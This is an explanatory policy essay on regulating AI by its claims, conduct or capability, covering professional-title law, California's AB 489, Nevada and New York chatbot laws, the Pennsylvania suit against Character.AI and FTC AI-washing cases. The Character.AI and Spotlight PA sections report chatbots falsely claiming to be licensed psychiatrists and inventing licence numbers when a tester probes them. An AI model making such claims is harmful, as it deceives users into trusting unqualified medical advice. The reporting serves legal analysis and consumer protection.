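# Regulating what AI systems claim to be versus what they actually do

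## Three things a rule can attach to: a claim, an act or an ability

AI laws differ in what triggers them. Some apply because of what a system or its seller claims, such as when a chatbot introduces itself as a doctor or an advertisement promises that an app can detect depression. Others apply because of what the system does in use, or because of what it is able to do. The choice matters because a company can quickly rewrite a product page without changing the product. Critics of rules about claims say these rules produce little more than boilerplate disclaimers. Defenders answer that false claims are themselves harmful and that regulators can catch them.

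A rule's trigger is the fact that brings a system under the rule. The trigger for a claim-based rule is what a system or its seller says about the system, in a title, an advertisement or a stated purpose. California's AB 489, for example, bars chatbots from implying that they hold a health care licence. The trigger for a conduct-based rule is what a system does in use, such as giving a particular person medical advice, however anyone describes the system or the advice. The trigger for a capability-based rule is what a system can do in tests, or a proxy for ability, such as the computing power used to train it.

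Legislators often pick different triggers for the same product. Gluck and Fryc (2026), in *Chatbot Definitional Approaches*, sorted American bills on "companion chatbots", systems that simulate a friend or partner. In California's SB 243 and the bills modelled on it, the trigger is the ability to simulate a social relationship, regardless of marketing. In New York's model, the trigger is behaviour: the system remembers earlier conversations, asks unprompted questions and keeps up a dialogue on personal topics. In the GUARD Act, a federal bill, the trigger is whether the developer designed or marketed the system to simulate a relationship.

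Small differences in wording can decide whether a law covers ChatGPT. New York exempts tools "primarily designed and marketed for" efficiency, research or technical help, while California exempts only systems "used only for" such purposes. *Regulating Artificial Intimacy* (Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello, 2026) concludes that California's law appears to cover ChatGPT and that New York's may or may not. New York's law is thus a hybrid, because it applies to systems based on what they do but exempts them based partly on what their marketing claims.

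### The trigger and the duty

What a rule demands once it applies is a separate matter. It may ban something, or require a disclosure, a test or a licence, or make somebody liable for damage. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, keep the two apart: a single trigger, they point out, could carry anything from a duty to publish information to the licences and constant inspections that nuclear power plants face. (Their own preferred trigger is a fact about the company, such as spending over $1 billion a year on AI research and development, so claims, acts and abilities do not exhaust the options.)

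*State Chatbot Laws Are Moving From Transparency to Risk Management*, a survey by the law firm Wiley, shows that state laws combine triggers and duties in various ways. Maine's law is triggered by conduct. It applies when a chatbot deals with a consumer in a way that could make a reasonable person think it is human, and it requires only disclosure that the chatbot is a machine. Tennessee's law is triggered by a claim, and it bans advertising an AI system as a qualified mental health professional. California's SB 243 is triggered by capability. It requires disclosures, a protocol against suicide and self-harm content, and annual reports from July 2027, and it lets injured users sue.

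A claim can also trigger the heaviest duties. In medical device law, what a maker says its product is for can decide whether the product needs a full safety review. The European Union's AI Act began from a similar idea. Aspen Digital's *Lineage Entries* describes the Commission's 2021 proposal as a risk framework organised around a system's intended purpose. Whether a rule attaches to a claim or to conduct therefore doesn't determine how strict it is.

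### Titles and work in the licensed professions

Governments faced the same choice in regulating workers long before they faced it with software. Title protection reserves a professional title for licence holders without reserving the work. A scope of practice is the set of acts that only a licence holder may perform. The National Governors Association's *Levels of Occupational Regulation* (2022) describes how American states combine the two. A licence protects both the title and the work. State certification protects only the title, so anyone may do the job but only some may call themselves "certified". Registration protects no title, but workers must register before they start.

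Australia regulates health workers mainly through the titles they use. *The use of protected titles by students and others* (Australian Emergency Law, 2018) explains that the National Law does not define a scope of practice or make it an offence to practise a registered profession without registration. Section 113 makes it an offence to use a title such as "nurse" in a way that could reasonably be expected to make people believe the user is registered. Lawyers call this "holding out", which means presenting oneself to the public as a member of a profession. The law also has some limits on practice, and the relevant division of the Government of Western Australia's *Health Practitioner Regulation National Law (Western Australia)* is headed "Title and practice protections".

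A protected title gives the public information. Ahpra's *What's the point of protected titles?* (2021), guidance from the Australian agency that registers health workers, calls titles "a sort of shorthand" for training, registration and professional standards. It also acknowledges that "cosmetic surgeon" was not a protected title at the time, so any medical practitioner could use it, and patients could reasonably assume specialist training that the practitioner did not have.

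British regulators had the same problem. CHRE's *Protecting the public from unregistered practitioners* (2010), a review by the body that then oversaw the UK's health regulators, found practitioners offering services under variants of reserved titles. The word "doctor" was not protected on its own because it is also an academic title, but falsely implying medical registration was an offence. Enforcement was also limited. The chiropractors' regulator had reported 55 suspected misuses of title to the police since 2002, and there had been 17 prosecutions. The maximum fine was £5,000.

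UK law protects neither the title "counsellor" nor the practice of counselling. In evidence to Parliament, the Unsafe Spaces Campaign reported that, by its own count, nearly one in four practitioners struck off by two voluntary professional bodies appeared to be still practising. A law reserving only the title would have made them stop calling themselves counsellors but left them free to keep seeing clients.

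Reserving work for license holders can save lives. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health*, a 2020 paper on American midwifery laws introduced between 1900 and 1940, compares places that adopted licensing at different times and finds that it cut maternal deaths by 7 to 8 percent. But *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (Kleiner and Soltas, 2022) estimates that licensing destroys on average 12 percent of the combined value that an occupation creates for its workers and customers, with workers bearing 70 percent of the loss. As the Minneapolis Fed's *The negative value of a job license* notes, this method depends on occupations that only some states license, so it provides little evidence about medicine or law, which every state licenses.

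The case for licensing looks weaker in home improvement. Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues (2024), in *Consumer Protection in an Online World*, found that stricter requirements were associated with less competition and higher prices, but no gain in customer satisfaction. Together, these findings plausibly suggest that restricting work to license holders is worthwhile where a mistake can kill and customers can't judge the worker beforehand. In these respects, advice on drug doses is more like midwifery than like tiling a bathroom.

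A middle way is to reserve a few risky acts and leave the rest of the job open. CHRE explains that in the UK, people who are not registered opticians can do some of a dispensing optician's work but may not fit contact lenses or supply glasses to children under 16. British Columbia likewise uses both "restricted activities" and "exclusive titles", according to *Who can do what*, a guide from CHCPBC, one of the province's health regulators.

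### One dose, four chatbots

Suppose a man with a sore knee tells a chatbot that he takes warfarin, a blood thinner, and asks how much ibuprofen to take. The chatbot gives him the ordinary adult dose with no warning. This answer is dangerous because ibuprofen raises the risk of serious bleeding in people on warfarin.

Versions of the chatbot can differ in whether they call themselves doctors and whether they add the disclaimer "this is not medical advice". Four simple hypothetical rules could apply to them. A title rule bans AI systems from calling themselves doctors (claim trigger, ban). A notice rule requires a disclaimer on every answer about health (conduct trigger, disclosure). A practice rule bans chatbots from giving an individual a drug dose without a licensed clinician (conduct trigger, ban). A testing rule requires developers of any model that can give individual dosing advice to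 test it for dangerous drug combinations before release (capability trigger, test).

| Version of the chatbot | Title rule | Notice rule | Practice rule | Testing rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Doctor", no disclaimer | Broken | Broken | Broken | Broken if the developer skipped the test |
| "Doctor", with disclaimer | Broken | Kept | Broken | Same |
| No title, no disclaimer | Kept | Broken | Broken | Same |
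| No title, with disclaimer | Kept | Kept | Broken | Same |

The dose is the same in every row. In the bottom row, the company has followed both rules about words, but the man is no safer unless the disclaimer leads him to ask a pharmacist. The testing rule applies equally to all four versions because neither a title nor a disclaimer changes what the model can do.

The second row is less certain than it looks. A test like Australia's depends on what people could reasonably be led to believe, so a prominent "I am not a real doctor" might correct the impression the title gives. "This is not medical advice" probably would not, since a real doctor could say it too.

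If the chatbot instead tells him to avoid ibuprofen and ask a pharmacist how much paracetamol is safe for him, this is good advice, and the title rule allows a chatbot without a title to give it. The practice rule as worded also allows it, but only because the reply contains no dose. A slightly broader ban, on all individual advice about medicines, would have prohibited this warning as well as the mistaken answer.

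### What each kind of rule has going for it

Claim-based rules leave useful services on the market, which is a large part of the case for them. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that certifying human workers informs buyers without eliminating many jobs or raising prices much. Claim-based rules also target deception directly. Someone who wrongly believes a doctor is answering has less reason to check the answer, and that belief is worth preventing even when the answer is right.

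Compliance with rules about claims is also cheap to check, at least at first. CHRE describes how the regulator of British architects audited public directories for unregistered people listed under the protected title, and a regulator could search app stores in much the same way. Proving a case in court costs more. The chiropractors' regulator hired private investigators before going to the police, and it said prosecutors widely doubted that such cases were worth public money. But the dentists' regulator, which prosecuted people for practising dentistry rather than for using the title, also reported obstacles, including missing evidence and uncooperative witnesses. Those problems are harder to avoid when the offence happens in a private room or a private chat.

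Conduct-based rules address the harm directly. The dose endangers the warfarin patient, and of the four rules only the practice rule forbids the chatbot to give it. But someone must define the forbidden act. Nebraska's guidance on when to license an occupation, quoted by the National Governors Association, requires that lawmakers can define the scope of practice "clearly and succinctly" and that the acts in it are not mostly things ordinary people do anyway. Dosing advice does not easily meet either condition, because the standard dose is printed on the packet and relatives often pass it on, while the licensed skill is fitting the dose to the patient.

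Loose definitions quickly widen what a rule covers. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite HB 1709, a Texas bill that lawmakers considered until March 2025. It covered AI systems that make decisions with a material effect on access to jobs, credit and other services. It defined "decision" so broadly that a small firm advertising a vacancy on social media might have needed an impact assessment, because the platform's algorithm chooses who sees the post.

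Capability-based rules can apply before anyone gets hurt, which makes them most attractive where one failure could be catastrophic. But they depend on measurement, which poses serious difficulties. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025) would rather regulate uses and impacts. They argue in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that technical properties such as model size and computing power are easy to measure but often poor proxies for harm, and that scores on general capability tests have only a tenuous link to performance on real tasks. A model might do well on a medical exam and still miss a mention of warfarin in a long, rambling message.

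Most governments also have not settled what they are measuring. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that 58 percent of the instruments it examines regulate general-purpose AI without defining it. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if discovering a dangerous ability triggers the law, developers gain a reason not to look for it. Requiring every developer above some other threshold to run the test avoids this problem, but the rule then relies on that threshold.

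### The boilerplate charge

Critics make two testable objections to claim-based rules. They say the rules do not lead readers to change what they do or companies to change their products.

Researchers can test the part about readers by giving people the same chatbot answer with and without a disclaimer and recording what they do next. In the warfarin case, they would record whether people take the dose or call a pharmacist first. Noticing the disclaimer or rating the chatbot as less trustworthy is not enough if people still take the dose without calling a pharmacist.

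There is reason to suspect that this part is at least partly true. Farronato and colleagues found that customers hiring for home improvements responded more to reviews than to a verified licence, though this doesn't mean they ignored the licence. Fraser and colleagues argue that notices reading "you are talking to a machine" impose little burden and may help some users, but that people can know a companion chatbot is not human and still grow attached to it. Their argument draws on the psychology of relationships, so it may not apply to someone who only wants to know how many tablets to take.

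To test whether a rule about claims changes how a company's product behaves, researchers can ask the product the same questions before and after the rule takes effect, ideally alongside similar products that the rule does not cover. If a chatbot drops the word "doctor", adds a disclaimer and still recommends ibuprofen to people on warfarin, the rule has changed how the product is described but not the advice it gives. If the chatbot starts asking about other medicines, or stops giving doses, the rule has changed its behaviour, even if no one reads the disclaimer. A disclaimer can also do some good when the company changes nothing else, for example if it sends one user in five to a pharmacist.

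The charge also fits some claim-based rules much better than others. Tennessee bans advertising an AI system as a mental health professional but doesn't require a disclaimer. The risk there is that a company will rename its product without changing it, like the practitioners who moved to variant titles. Where a product's stated purpose triggers a safety review, a company could escape the review by rewriting the purpose. Maine's law is triggered by conduct but requires only a notice. If readers ignore notices, the charge applies to Maine's law as much as to any rule about titles.

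## Bans on AI claiming a professional licence or human identity

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025), in force since January 2026, is close to a pure ban on claims. It restricts only words that make people think a chatbot's health advice comes from a licence holder, not the advice itself. Its operative part is less than a page long, and most of its force comes from older laws it draws on.

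### How AB 489 works

California already had statutes making it a crime for unlicensed people to use certain professional words and initials, such as "M.D." AB 489 makes all such provisions in the state's health licensing code enforceable against anyone who "develops or deploys" an AI system that uses the reserved terms. Relying on existing statutes instead of adding a new list keeps the law short, and if legislators reserve a new title for nurses, the ban should extend to chatbots automatically. But if no statute reserves a title, this part of the law doesn't cover it.

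A second clause fills some of those gaps by banning any term, letter or phrase that implies a licensed human is providing the AI system's care or advice. An app that displays "your nurse is typing" while a model writes the reply would break this clause. A chatbot that describes itself as an AI with a medical licence would not break it, because the description doesn't imply that a human is involved, but it would probably break the borrowed rules about titles.

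Both clauses apply to a system's "advertising or functionality". The Act doesn't define functionality, but the natural reading includes what the system writes in a conversation. A company that removed every medical title from its website could still violate the Act if its model told a user "as a doctor, I'd recommend this". Each use of a banned term is a separate violation. AB 489 sets no fine of its own, so the penalty depends on which profession's rules the system broke.

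The state's health licensing boards enforce the law, and the statute indicates that they can act against software developers they don't license. It gives the appropriate board jurisdiction over violations and lets that board seek an injunction. According to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis*, a board can seek an injunction against any "person" who breaks the law it administers, though the director of the Department of Consumer Affairs must approve the request.

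The California Board of Psychology's *Health Advice from Artificial Intelligence*, an advisory on the new law, is less clear about who the ban covers. It first says the ban applies to "any person, business, or organization", but later describes violations as acts by a person or entity "regulated by the Board". Much of the rest concerns how psychologists and trainees should use AI. The sanctions it lists are cease-and-desist letters, citations and formal discipline, and the last is little threat to a company that has no licence. An advisory can't narrow a statute, so the boards very likely do have power over developers, but it is unclear whether a board used to disciplining psychologists will take a software company to court.

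The Medical Board's staff thought the law added little to the board's powers, because the Medical Practice Act already prohibited this conduct. They planned to introduce a new code for tracking complaints in January 2026, and the counts would show whether patients complain and whether the board acts. The staff recorded no opposition to the bill, perhaps because AI companies expected it to have little effect on them.

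### Nevada and other states

Nevada's AB 406, in force since July 2025, covers only mental and behavioural health, but it restricts claims about what an AI system can do as well as what it is. AI providers in Nevada may not state or imply that a system is a therapist, a psychiatrist or a doctor, or state that it can provide professional mental health care. A company whose chatbot treated depression as well as a therapist in a good clinical trial would probably still break the law by advertising the result. *Consideration of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Regulation and Disclosure Requirements* (Helms, 2025), a memo for the California board that licenses therapists, reproduces the law and compares it with other states' efforts.

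AB 406 also regulates conduct. Providers may not offer a system "specifically programmed" to deliver a service that would count as professional mental health care if a human delivered it. This covers an app built to deliver a course of psychotherapy for depression, but probably not a general chatbot that suggests the same exercises to a sad user, because nobody programmed it specifically for therapy. The ban on what the system itself says is similarly limited to cases where the provider "knowingly" causes or programs the system to make the prohibited statement. A company whose model invents credentials therefore has some defence, at least until a complaint makes it aware of the problem.

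Tennessee bans advertising an AI system as a mental health professional but does not restrict what the system does under that ban. An Illinois law of August 2025 allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy and limits AI to supporting tasks such as scheduling and record-keeping. A Pennsylvania bill, HB 1993, would restrict both what AI systems claim and what they do, much as Nevada does. Florida's HB 281, a bill for the 2026 session, would restrict only how licensed clinicians use AI, so it would not affect a companion app with no clinicians on its staff.

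### When advice counts as a claim

A federal bill distinguishes least clearly between what a chatbot claims and what it does. The *Curbing Harmful AI Tools By Offering Transparency Act* (2026), or CHATBOT Act, which Representative Kevin Mullin introduced in the U.S. House, would ban chatbot output and advertising that a reasonable user would take to "indicate or imply" a professional licence. It covers health care, law, finance, insurance and accounting.

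The bill defines "imply" broadly. The definition covers statements about credentials and made-up professional experience, as well as "authoritative and conclusive" advice of a kind users would understand as typically coming only from a practitioner. It excludes general information and procedural guidance that isn't specific to the user's circumstances.

In the earlier example, a man who takes warfarin asks how much ibuprofen he can have. If a chatbot gives him a dose without using a professional title, it has made no claim about itself, and AB 489 does not apply. Under Mullin's definition, the confident, personal advice could itself be the claim. But the correct answer, "Don't take ibuprofen with warfarin," is just as conclusive and just as specific to him. The definition makes a ban on claims partly a ban on conduct, with the same difficulty separating good advice from bad.

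The bill's wording may undo much of this. It bans output that implies a licence "and" falsely implies that a licensed human provided or verified it. Read literally, the ban covers only output that does both, so a chatbot that openly describes itself as software could give conclusive advice without violating it. A court might instead read the sentence as two separate bans. That reading better fits the sponsor's apparent aim, since the broad definition of "imply" would otherwise have little effect.

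Even on the broader reading, companies could adapt by softening the model's wording. "Many adults take 400 mg" is less conclusive than "take 400 mg", but the man may take the same dose after reading either. The definition also depends on what users expect, so the ban will cover less as more people get personal medical answers from chatbots and fewer assume that such answers come only from practitioners.

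### Claiming to be human

Laws about human identity range from notice requirements, like Maine's, to outright bans. New York's first AI companion law, enacted in May 2025, also requires operators to tell users that they are not dealing with a human, according to *New York Senate Bill S3008C*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws. Such a notice does not stop the chatbot from talking about its feelings afterwards.

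New York's second law covers those messages. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) lists twelve "unsafe" features that operators may not provide to minors. Several concern claims. A chatbot may not suggest to a minor that it is human, is alive or feels human emotions, or imply that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user. Telling a minor "I'm your therapist" would break the law even if no statute reserves the title. Other features concern conduct, including flattery, encouraging secrecy, and using personal details that the user shared more than twelve hours earlier.

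The ban covers any suggestion that the chatbot is a "real or fictional" human character, so a chatbot playing Sherlock Holmes for a 15-year-old appears to break the law even if both treat it as a game.

The law also covers far more products than its predecessor. It applies to generative AI systems that hold a conversation and give "ongoing, adaptive responses". The Business Council of New York State objected in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, a memo on an earlier version with the same wording, that this covered every generative AI tool with a text or voice interface. The exemptions support that objection. The 2025 law left ChatGPT's status uncertain because its exemption depends partly on marketing, but the new law exempts a research tool only if it can't respond on other topics. ChatGPT can, so OpenAI would struggle to argue that the law doesn't apply. Operators must keep the listed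 features switched off until they have checked that a user is an adult, and they may not rely on the user's word alone unless regulations later allow it.

Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, quotes Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, who warns that several of the ban's categories are broad or undefined. One of them covers outputs framed as the chatbot's "personal opinions". On a strict reading, it would bar a chatbot from telling a child in trouble "I think you should tell your parents about this", which most adults would want it to say.

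The four main texts also differ in who can enforce them and how much a violation can cost:

| Text | Who can enforce it | Penalty per violation |
|---|---|---|
| California AB 489 | Health licensing boards | Depends on the borrowed law |
| Nevada AB 406 | A state health agency | Up to $15,000 |
| CHATBOT Act (bill) | Federal Trade Commission, state attorneys general, injured users | In state and private suits, actual loss or up to $5,000, whichever is greater; courts can triple it for users if the violation was wilful |
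| New York S. 9051-B | State attorney general | Up to $25,000, plus damages and repayment of profits |

### Pennsylvania v. Character Technologies

On 1 May 2026, Pennsylvania sued Character Technologies under an existing law, the state's Medical Practice Act. The company's platform, Character.AI, lets users create chatbot characters and talk to those made by other people. The allegations below come from the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), and no court has yet tested them.

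A state investigator in Harrisburg opened a free account and searched for "psychiatry", which brought up many characters. He chose "Emilie", whose description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." By mid-April, users had interacted with Emilie about 45,500 times. The investigator wrote to Emilie that he had been feeling sad, empty, tired and unmotivated. Emilie mentioned depression and asked whether he wanted to book an assessment. When he asked if she could assess whether medication might help, she answered that technically she could, because it was "within my remit as a Doctor".

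Emilie then said she had trained at Imperial College London, had practised for seven years and was registered as a psychiatrist in the UK. When the investigator asked whether she was licensed in Pennsylvania, she said she was, mentioned a stint in Philadelphia, and gave a licence number, PS306189, which is not valid for practising medicine in the state.

Pennsylvania brings one claim on two grounds, holding out and unlawful practice. The grounds overlap because the state's statute defines unauthorised medical practice to include claiming to be authorised, whether through a title or otherwise. The evidence for holding out is strong, since Emilie used a doctor's title and gave a false licence number. There is less evidence of practice in the ordinary sense. Emilie discussed symptoms and offered to do an assessment, but the state does not allege that Emilie completed one or recommended a drug.

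The effect of a ruling against the company would depend heavily on its legal ground. If the company loses only for holding Emilie out as a licensed professional, it could comply by removing titles and licence numbers, and a renamed Emilie could go on discussing depression with users. If discussing a person's symptoms and offering to assess them is itself medical practice, removing the title would not help, and the ruling would also threaten general chatbots that have never claimed to be doctors.

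The state also has to connect Emilie's words to Character Technologies, which did not itself tell the investigator that it was a doctor. A user created Emilie, according to the law firm Dechert, and the model made up the number. Pennsylvania argues that the company practises medicine by "allowing" the character to talk to the public while posing as a doctor. In California, AB 489 settles much of this question by naming those who develop or deploy a system. Pennsylvania has to get the same result from a statute written for people, as California's Medical Board staff believed they could.

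Character Technologies responds that its characters are fictional, that they exist for role-play, and that prominent disclaimers accompany every chat. In Dechert's account, the company argues that a user who knows an interaction is fictional can't reasonably claim to have relied on it. That argument would suit a lawsuit by an injured user better than it suits this one. Pennsylvania is asking for an order to stop, not for damages, and the Act expressly doesn't require proof that anyone was injured. (New York's pending S7263 would stop chatbot operators from escaping liability by telling users that the system isn't human.)

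The fiction defence is stronger as an argument that nobody held themselves out as a doctor. An actor who plays a surgeon on television isn't claiming a licence, but a television surgeon doesn't ask about the viewer's own symptoms or produce a local licence number when the viewer asks for one. The disclaimer also helps the company here, because labelling everything the character says as fiction contradicts the claim to be licensed. But Emilie contradicts the label just when the user is trying to find out which is true.

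### The case after the bankruptcy

The company filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. No ruling in the Pennsylvania case appears to have been reported by early December. A bankruptcy filing automatically halts most lawsuits against a company, but many government actions to enforce regulatory laws are exempt. Pennsylvania's request for an injunction seems to fit this exemption well, but states can't assume it applies. Law360's *Pa. Ch. 7 Judge Pans NJ AG In Remanding 'Ghost Gun' Suit* describes a bankruptcy judge chiding New Jersey's attorney general for assuming that her suit against an alleged seller of gun kits was exempt.

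Two days after the filing, a coalition of state attorneys general tried to use the sale to get what Pennsylvania had sought in court. They notified the bankruptcy court of conditions they wanted any buyer to meet, citing the Pennsylvania case. The conditions included removing characters that present themselves as therapists, doctors or attorneys, and ending misleading claims about whether characters are human, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). Rijo (2026) found in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* that the company's draft sale contract contained none of the states' nine conditions, though the court could still add terms when it approves a sale.

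On 2 December the company named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the buyer for the platform, with a bid of over $32 million. In the announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company's chief executive said the platform would keep operating and the new owner was committed to upholding its safety standards. *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (Faisal, 2026) reported that a hearing on 7 and 8 December would decide whether the sale could go through. The terms of the sale may now matter more to Emilie's users than the lawsuit, because an order against the old company might not bind the new owner.

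### Spotlight PA's test of other chatbots

In June 2026 the news organisation Spotlight PA imitated the state's investigation on other services and found more cases like Emilie. According to White's *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI*, a reporter identified ten popular companion and role-playing chatbots and either picked a ready-made doctor character or, where necessary, wrote a description to create one. The reporter then listed symptoms and asked for a diagnosis. Chatbots on five sites (Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi) claimed to be licensed in Pennsylvania and gave false licence numbers when prompted. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini made no such claim in the same circumstances.

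The test is small, and White doesn't report how many times the reporter tried each chatbot or how hard he pushed. The result of five out of ten therefore can't be used to estimate how common the problem is across the industry, or how often users meet a chatbot falsely claiming to be a doctor. It does show that the problem extends beyond one company. The results for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini also suggest that false licence claims are partly a product choice, since developers can evidently make models much less likely to invent a licence number.

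The five failures were not equally serious. Talkie offered a ready-made "Dr. Jenna" with more than 37,000 "connectors". The character suggested depression as a possible cause of the symptoms and gave its licence number as "12345". A user could come across it and be fooled, though the number itself is unconvincing. Replika's chatbot at first said it couldn't give advice and recommended a healthcare provider. It produced a licence number only after the reporter told it that it was a doctor, and a user who had just typed that instruction would be unlikely to believe the answer.

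Disclaimers did not prevent any of this. White found that many of the sites, including Character.AI, prominently label the chats as fiction, while others put similar warnings in their terms of service. Kindroid pointed to its terms when the reporter asked for comment. It also said that a model playing a physician has no access to the state's register and will invent a plausible licence number just as it would invent a patient's history. Replika said it had "taken measures" in response to concerns raised in the Pennsylvania suit but gave no details. If that is true, a lawsuit against one company led a competitor to change its product, though evidently not enough to stop it from giving a false licence number.

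### Why generated claims are harder to police

A regulator can find an advertisement with a search, and the company that publishes it has normally approved the wording. A chatbot describes itself in a private conversation, in words that may never appear again, and can do so without anyone at the company seeing them. In Emilie's case, one user wrote the character, another asked about the licence, and the model supplied the number. Pennsylvania says the platform has more than eighteen million characters, so checking them by hand is not realistic.

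Searching for banned words wouldn't solve the problem either. "Doctor" is a reasonable word in a hospital drama, and Emilie could have claimed a psychiatric practice without using it. Replika's changed answer shows that the result also depends on what the user typed earlier. Before a regulator or company can prove whether a product breaks the law, it must decide which conversations count as a fair test.

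Penalties for each violation are hard to set sensibly. If one in a hundred of Emilie's 45,500 interactions contained a false claim to be a psychiatrist, the total at Nevada's maximum of $15,000 each would be about $6.8 million. If every interaction contained one, it would be over $680 million, for a single character on a platform that sold for $32 million. A regulator would need the company's chat logs to know which figure was closer.

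False claims are easier to investigate when a chatbot makes them than when a person does. Investigating a suspected unlicensed therapist takes a witness or an undercover appointment, but Pennsylvania's investigator needed only a free account to test a chatbot. He could have repeated the conversation with a hundred other characters. A regulator could automate such tests and publish the questions in advance, so that companies knew which tests their products had to pass.

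To pass, a company would have to change the model or filter its replies, because editing the website would not be enough. Rules about generated claims therefore affect the product itself, which critics of claim-based rules usually do not concede, but how much they change it is less certain. A developer could train Emilie to drop its professional role whenever someone asks about its licence, yet still let it assess the same patient for depression in the next message.

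## Advertising law and unproven claims about what AI can do

AB 489 and similar laws ban specific claims by AI companies, whereas Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive business practices in general. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can therefore act against a false claim about an AI product without an AI-specific law. Its usual target in these cases is AI washing, meaning false or unsupported claims about using AI or about what an AI product can do.

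### How the FTC decides that a claim is deceptive

Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or how they use it. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the seller meant to deceive. It usually presumes that explicit claims are material, since companies rarely pay to advertise things buyers don't care about.

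The FTC judges what an advertisement claims by the overall impression it leaves, which can be false even if every sentence is true. Suppose a company advertises that its app "learned from 500 cardiologists". This may accurately describe the training data, but many people would take it to mean that the app is about as good as a cardiologist, and the company would have to defend that claim too. If the advertisement targets a particular group, such as hospital managers, the FTC asks how a reasonable member of that group would read it.

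AI cases rely heavily on the rule on evidence. A second policy statement, from 1984, requires a seller to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it, because such a claim implies that the seller has evidence. A seller with none therefore misleads buyers even if the claim later turns out to be true. The amount of evidence required depends partly on how much damage a false claim could do. A company that advertised a chatbot as giving "safe advice on your medicines" would need serious tests, and a competent tester would surely ask it about taking warfarin with ibuprofen. A company that advertised the same chatbot as "a new way to explore health topics" would need far less evidence.

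The 1983 statement explains that accurate text in the small print may not correct a false headline, because reasonable people may read only the headline. A disclaimer therefore counts only if it changes the impression people take away. If the headline says "robot lawyer" and the last line says "not a substitute for a lawyer", most readers will never see the last line, and the rest will have to guess which statement to believe. A limit within the claim works better, as in "98% accurate on student essays". The boilerplate charge is thus weaker against this body of law than against laws that merely require a notice, since a company can't make a false claim lawful by adding boilerplate.

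### DoNotPay, the "robot lawyer"

DoNotPay sold subscriptions to an online service it called "the world's first robot lawyer". According to the FTC's analysis of the settlement, the company claimed that the service could draft "ironclad" demand letters, contracts and small-claims complaints, and challenge speeding tickets. The website also displayed praise supposedly from the Los Angeles Times. Techdirt, quoting the FTC's complaint, reported that it came from a high-school student's opinion piece on a site the newspaper runs for young contributors.

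The FTC's complaint, announced in September 2024, mainly charged that DoNotPay had no evidence for comparing its service to a human lawyer. According to a passage quoted by Gizmodo, the company's employees had not tested the quality and accuracy of most of its legal features' output, and it had not employed or retained any attorneys to do so. When the FTC announced the final order, it repeated the charge that the company never tested whether its "AI lawyer" performed at a human lawyer's level.

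The complaint also challenged two narrower claims as false or misleading (FTC, 2025). DoNotPay had said it could check a small business's website for breaches of federal and state law using only the customer's email address. It had also advertised features as part of a general subscription that did not include them.

On the main charge, the FTC did not need to show that DoNotPay's documents were bad. Some may have been good, since parking ticket appeals are short and formulaic, but that would have been no defence for a company that had not checked their quality.

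DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC's *Decision and Order*, issued in January 2025, required the company to pay $193,000 and email people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. DoNotPay may not claim that its service operates like a human lawyer unless it already has evidence that this is true. The evidence must come from objective work by qualified people, using methods the profession generally accepts. The same standard applies to performance claims about any other online professional service the company offers. The order lasts at least 20 years, and FTC staff may pose as customers to check compliance.

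The order does not restrict the product. DoNotPay can keep selling the same letters, written by the same software, without having to test them or hire a lawyer. If it advertised only "fill in this form and get a letter", it would need very little evidence to support that claim.

Two advocacy groups asked the FTC to go further. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) wanted clear disclaimers about possible errors in the legal advice, and the Center for AI and Digital Policy wanted audits before release and throughout the service's life. The FTC declined both requests, telling the Center that the evidence requirement dealt sufficiently with the company's claims "without specifically mandating testing and auditing". That is a fair answer if DoNotPay keeps comparing itself to a lawyer, but the requirement gives it no reason to test if it drops the comparison. The refusal of EPIC's request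 counts against the criticism that claim-based rules just produce disclaimers, because here the regulator declined to require one.

The email to customers was also of limited use. The FTC told commenters that it would inform subscribers about the limitations of the legal features, but the text in the order says that the FTC considered some of the advertising false and unsupported, and that the company has agreed to change it. The email doesn't mention any fault in the documents or suggest that customers have theirs checked, so someone with a pending small-claims case would not learn from it whether the filing was sound.

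### What other settlements required

DoNotPay was one of the first cases in Operation AI Comply, a group of FTC actions announced in September 2024. In a later case, Workado had advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98 percent accurate. The FTC alleged that independent testing found 53 percent accuracy on general-purpose text, little better than chance. Krawiec (2026) writes in *The FTC Enters New Chapter In Its Approach To Artificial Intelligence*, an article from the law firm Skadden, that the final order of August 2025 requires evidence for such claims but no payment. accessiBe paid $1 million over claims that its AI tools could make websites meet accessibility guidelines.

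In some cases the AI was mostly incidental to the scheme. Click Profit and its co-defendants faced judgments of more than $20 million for falsely claiming to use advanced AI, among other deceptive practices. In August 2025 the FTC also sued Air AI, which sold small businesses "conversational AI" for phone calls, over its promises about earnings and refunds.

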